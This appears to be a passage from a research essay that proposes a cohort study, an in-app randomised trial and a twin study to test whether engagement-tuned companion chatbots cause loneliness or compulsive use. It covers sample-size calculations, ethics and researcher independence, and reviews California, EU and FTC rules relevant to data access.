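Waiting for the grief to pass would only partly help. In the study by Do and colleagues, stress declined by about 0.4% a day after the initial jump. At that rate, which is uncertain, the average increase would disappear in about 15 days. Grief for a companion of several years could last much longer, and by the time it faded many users might have found a replacement. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down with about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another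 platform. A shutdown that only moves people to a different app doesn't meet the first condition for an instrument.

Advance warning seems to reduce the sense of loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. Letting users wind down over several months would make a better natural experiment and be kinder to them.

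A 14-year-old who would have joined Character.AI in 2026, but cannot because of the age limit, has no companion to lose, so grief would not distort a study of this group. If researchers had surveyed the loneliness of 14-year-olds every year, they could check whether it departed from its earlier trend once the limit took effect. They would not know which 14-year-olds would have used the app, so the effect on a few would be averaged over the whole age group, and other events in 2026 could also change the trend. But the comparison would measure how the chatbot affects people who start using it, which no study of users who lose access can do.

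## How to design a study that could settle the question

Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, but not to a lonely childhood or years of heavy use, so no single study can answer the whole question. Three linked studies could answer most of it. The first would be a cohort study, which would survey the same people repeatedly, starting before they first use a companion chatbot. The second would be a randomised trial inside a real companion app. The third would add questions about chatbots to twin registers, which list twins who have agreed to take part in research. All three would use the same questionnaire, so that they measure compulsive use in the same way.

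### A cohort from before first use

The cohort would be people who have never used a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if they use one at work. People who have never used AI at all would be too hard to find, and Zhao and colleagues point out that their number is shrinking. But many people still don't use AI for company. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before their 2025 trial, 33% said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly.

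The first survey would measure loneliness, social ties, depression and anxiety, and compulsive use of games, social media and gambling. Researchers would repeat it every three months for at least two years. They would add short weekly surveys when someone starts using a companion chatbot, because people can form an opinion of a new one within a month.

A cohort study that began tracking people before they used companion chatbots could show whether those who later started were already becoming lonelier. Researchers would compare these new users with people who had similar records but had not started. Events such as a breakup could still distort this comparison, so the study would be better at measuring selection than harm.

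### A trial inside a companion app

The trial would randomly assign new adult users of a companion app who agree to take part to either the app as sold or a plainer version. The app as sold might send notifications at night, remember earlier conversations and give users reasons to stay when they say goodbye. People would use their version as much or as little as they liked for six months.

Recruiting inside the app would also be much easier than recruiting elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants for their two-week ban. At that rate, researchers would have to screen almost 200,000 people to fill a trial of 15,700.

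Researchers could test several features at once by randomising each one separately. For example, half of the people who get notifications and half of those who don't would get a chatbot that resists goodbyes. Everyone in the trial would then contribute to the test of each feature. Kirk and colleagues did this with topic and memory, so they had about 1,000 people in each group for both comparisons, although only about 400 received each dose of relationship-seeking.

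New users would answer questions about loneliness, depression and social ties before their first conversation. If a fifth are vulnerable, researchers could invite all of them and a quarter of the others, so that vulnerable people make up half the trial.

### Questions for twins

Some twin registers already hold years of data on members' mental health and media habits from before companion chatbots were common. Researchers would ask the twins when they first used a chatbot for companionship, which product they used and whether they had tried to cut down. They would use the same wording to ask about games, social media and gambling.

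The most useful pairs to study would be identical twins where only one twin uses a companion chatbot. Researchers would also need to ask about events that happened to only one twin, such as a divorce.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each of the four accounts predicts. "Total compulsive use" means the share of people who compulsively use any technology, including the chatbot.

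| Account | Cohort | Trial | Identical twins who differ in use | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the harm | New users start out like everyone else, then get worse | Total compulsive use is higher with the tuned version | The user is worse off, by as much as users differ from unrelated non-users | No gap opens in the cohort, and twins don't differ |
| Selection | New users were already worse off, and the gap doesn't grow | Total compulsive use is the same with both versions | No difference | Total compulsive use is higher with the tuned version |
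| Both | New users were already worse off, and the gap grows | Total compulsive use is higher with the tuned version | The user is worse off, but by less than users differ from unrelated non-users | New users were no worse off beforehand, or the gap never grows |
| Differential effect | The gap grows mainly among people who were already vulnerable | The tuned version raises total compulsive use mainly among vulnerable people | The difference appears mainly in pairs who were vulnerable before either used a chatbot | The effect is the same in vulnerable people and others, with too little uncertainty to hide a meaningful difference |

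The same result from both versions in the trial would count against engagement tuning as a cause, but both versions might still be harmful. Only the cohort and twin studies compare users with non-users. In both, a breakup could lead someone to start using a chatbot and also make them prone to compulsive use, so the chatbot would look like the cause. Agreement between these two studies would therefore be less convincing than agreement between either one and the trial.

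The trial could also show how far to trust the cohort. Outside the trial, some users of the same app will choose to turn off notifications. Researchers could compare them with users who leave notifications on, adjust for earlier loneliness and other risks, and check whether the result matches the trial's. A mismatch would mean the adjustments had missed something important, while a match would make them more believable for questions that no trial can test, such as the effect of five years of use.

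### Does compulsive use rise or only move?

To find out whether a tuned chatbot creates new compulsive users or only draws existing ones away from games or gambling, researchers would measure both compulsive use of the chatbot and compulsive use of any technology. They would include everyone assigned to each version, even people who deleted the app.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 people with the plain version use the chatbot compulsively, compared with 40 of every 1,000 with the tuned one. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 people with the plain version use some technology compulsively, whether the chatbot or something else. If that total is 110 with the tuned version, the ten extra cases are people who would not otherwise have used any technology compulsively. If it is still 100, they are people who would have used another technology compulsively.

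| People per 1,000 with the tuned version who use any technology compulsively | What happened to the ten extra cases |
|---|---|
| 110 | All ten are new |
| 104 | Four are new and six moved from another product |
| 100 | All ten moved from another product |

The share that moved is:

1 − (rise in compulsive use of any technology / rise in compulsive use of the chatbot)

The questionnaire has to include the same questions about every product. With ten questions about chatbots and one about games, researchers would miss many compulsive gamers, and those who later switched to chatbots would look like new cases of compulsive use. Researchers would also need records from the whole phone, since the chatbot app's records cannot show that someone has stopped playing a game. A compulsive gamer who becomes compulsive about a chatbot too would still count as one compulsive user, so researchers should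 record how many products each person struggles with and how much harm results.

### How many people the studies need

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups of equal size, each group needs

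n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, needs about 1,570 people in each group. For two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the formula is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| What the trial should detect | People needed in each group |
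|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| The same effect, when encouragement changes use in only 20% of people | 39,000 |
| Compulsive chatbot use of 4% against 3% | 5,300 |
| Compulsive use of any technology of 11% against 10% | 14,700 |
| An effect 0.10 standard deviations larger in vulnerable people, who are half the sample | 6,300 |
| The same, when vulnerable people are a fifth of the sample | 9,800 |

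The second row covers a design in which researchers offer a random half of people a free subscription to a companion app. If the offer changes use in only 20% of people, an effect of 0.10 on those people averages out to 0.02 across the whole group. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, so a study that changes the app itself needs far fewer.

Testing whether the effect differs between vulnerable people and others takes more participants because it compares two uncertain estimates. If half the sample is vulnerable, researchers estimate each effect from half as many participants, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect, and the trial needs four times as many people for the same precision. If the tuned version affected vulnerable people by 0.15 standard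 deviations and others by 0.10, the difference would be only 0.05, and each group would need about 25,000 people.

Recruiting many vulnerable people helps most if the harm falls mainly on them. Suppose the rate of compulsive chatbot use is 4% in one group and 3% in the other. Those rates could reflect 12% and 7% among the vulnerable fifth of users, and 2% in both groups among everyone else. The study could then detect the effect with about 540 vulnerable people in each group. The substitution test would also need fewer people. If all the extra cases were new, compulsive use of any technology might rise from 30% to 35% among vulnerable people, and the study could detect that rise with 1,370 of them in each group instead of 14,700 ordinary users.

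A reasonable target is therefore 6,300 people in each group at the end of the trial, half of them vulnerable. If a fifth drop out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, researchers would need to recruit about 7,900 for each group. Chai's tests of its reward model had groups of about 10,000 new users, so a company could recruit this many people.

Even a trial of this size would be too small to study the most severe outcomes. Diel and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. A trial would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect an increase from 0.15% to 0.20%.

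The size of the cohort needed depends on how many people take up a companion. If 15% do, about 6,200 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness between new users and similar non-users. Detecting a difference between 4% and 3% in new cases of compulsive technology use would require about 23,000 people. The cohort would need to be larger still to allow for dropouts and to adjust for earlier differences between people.

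A twin study needs enough identical pairs in which only one twin uses a companion. If identical twins' loneliness scores correlate at 0.4, detecting a gap of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 940 such pairs. If one identical pair in eight fits that description, researchers would have to survey 7,500 identical pairs. But if the measure of use is as unreliable as in the earlier example, where comparing identical twins revealed only 61% of the true effect, they would need to survey about 20,000. The British study of media use covered about 4,000 pairs, identical and fraternal combined, so several countries would have to pool their twin registers.

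### Guarding against false results

Researchers should choose one main outcome and publish it, along with their planned analysis, before the first person joins. If they tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they would have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if chatbots had no effect. In the trial, the main outcome could be the share of people who report at six months that they have repeatedly failed to limit their chatbot use and that this use has harmed their sleep, work, study or relationships. Loneliness and compulsive use of any technology would be secondary outcomes.

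**Logged use.** The app would record when and how long people chat, and the phone would record time in other apps. In the study's last month, all participants could set their own daily limit. The app would not enforce the limit but would count how often they broke it. At the start, researchers should ask for permission to collect these records. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, where sharing ChatGPT records was optional, only 326 of 442 people shared them.

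A **negative control** is an outcome that the chatbot could not have caused, so an apparent effect on it indicates bias. In the cohort, researchers might check whether new users are more likely to develop hay fever. If they are, they probably differ from non-users in ways that the adjustments missed, or they report more symptoms of every kind. Twin registers allow a better check. If the twin who uses a companion in 2027 was already the lonelier one in 2017, the chatbot could not have caused that difference.

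Participants who delete the app after a week should still receive every survey, because their results count toward the version they were assigned. People leaving the study is a more serious problem, especially if the losses differ between groups. Zhao and colleagues' statistical method assumes that the data they collected account for any relevant differences between people who left and people who stayed, and nobody can check this from the answers of those who stayed. Researchers could instead pick a few hundred dropouts at random, offer them much more money for a five-minute survey, and use their answers to represent the other dropouts.

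Pay can also keep people in a study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks and let participants miss one session a week. Of the people who started, 91% reached the final session, with no difference between the groups.

After six months, researchers would switch everyone to the plain version and survey them again six and twelve months later. If people from the tuned group still struggle to control their use of some technology, the harm caused by the tuned design has continued after its removal. If the groups become alike within weeks, removing the feature would probably help existing users quickly.

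The app should record which model and which hidden instructions produced each reply. If the company updates the model during the trial, it should update both groups on the same day, so that they still differ only in the features under test. Researchers could then check whether the effect changed after the update. The cohort and the twin study would need to record at least the product's name and the dates of use, which researchers could later match to the company's records.

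### Ethics

The trial would give vulnerable people a product that might harm them, but the tuned group would get only the app they had already chosen to download, and nobody would get a version more aggressive than the one on sale. Companies already run such tests on their users, usually without asking whether anyone is losing control, and a trial with informed consent and medical supervision would treat people better than those tests do.

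An independent board should review the results during the trial and have the power to stop it. If the board checked five times at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference in compulsive use when there was none. It should therefore require stronger evidence before stopping the trial over compulsive use, but act on weaker evidence when the difference is in suicide attempts or other serious harm.

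The trial also needs to protect individual participants. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, but they pressed it only for technical problems. Someone who cannot stop chatting is unlikely to press such a button, so the app could alert a clinician when a person chats for more than, say, six hours a day for a week. The same rule would have to apply to both groups, or the clinician's help would create a difference between them. That help would also make the trial underestimate the harm from the ordinary app, which has no clinician, but researchers should accept this to protect participants.

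When the study ends, participants should keep their companion and past conversations, because losing them suddenly could cause grief. Researchers should also tell participants which version they had. Kirk and colleagues explained their aims to everyone at the end of their trial and gave them information about relationships with AI.

Researchers should not assign minors to a tuned version of a chatbot, because children can't give full consent and their parents may not understand what they are agreeing to. Minors could still join the cohort with a parent's permission, since researchers would only observe them. Changes in the law may provide a substitute for a trial for minors.

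### Who pays and who controls the results

The trial needs a company's cooperation, but the company has a financial interest in the result. The company could pay into a fund that an independent body manages, instead of paying the researchers directly. A written contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find. The company could have 30 days to point out trade secrets or private information, but no power to delay or veto the paper.

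The company would also run the software, so it could influence the trial without altering the data. It might make the plain version slow or dull so that people leave it, or soften the tuned one. Researchers should hold the list of who is in which group and regularly read a random sample of replies from both versions. They should also receive the raw usage records during the trial, rather than a summary at the end.

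A company that is confident in its product would gain credible evidence from such a trial. Other companies have little reason to volunteer, since they lose nothing if the question stays unanswered. Regulators could require a trial before a company may offer certain engagement features, as they do for new drugs.

### What the law now makes available

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, but neither gives researchers access to users' data. The earlier one (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may contain nothing else, and the state will publish the data. A company with twice as many users, or with a more sensitive system for detecting users in crisis, would report more referrals even if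 its chatbot were no more harmful.

The governor signed the other law in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must pay for independent child safety audits, the first by January 2029. The full reports will remain confidential if the state's attorney general obtains them, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably includes many dedicated companion apps.

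The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the law that would have given qualified researchers anonymised, aggregated data from the audits, but the final law does not include this plan. The law also restricts what companies may do with children's personal information, which could make them reluctant to share usage records even for research.

The law's rules for minors may be more useful to researchers than its audits. From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Researchers could compare teenagers in California with teenagers in other states before and after that date, without having to assign the limits themselves. They should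 include all teenagers in each state, whatever their settings, because parents who relax the limits may differ from those who don't.

This natural experiment would test several changes at once. The same law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or discouraging them from taking breaks. If compulsive use fell, researchers couldn't tell which rule was responsible. Companies might also shut minors out altogether, or apply the rules across the whole country, which would leave no comparison group.

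European law offers researchers more data. In August 2026, the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study such risks. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of little help in studying private conversations.

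It is not yet clear whether this access covers companion conversations, which mostly take place in ChatGPT's chat function. The EU classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the chat function may or may not count as a related system that the rules also cover. The rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they do not cover smaller companion apps. Researchers with access to the data could not randomise anything, but they could ask OpenAI for the results of tests it has already run, including how the extra minutes were distributed among users.

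In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the seven companies that received orders: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The makers of Replika and Chai are not among them.

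In June 2026, MLex (2026) described the FTC's report as forthcoming, and the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it could give lawmakers the empirical evidence they lack. The report would help researchers most if it included the companies' own randomised tests of engagement features, with separate results for the heaviest users.
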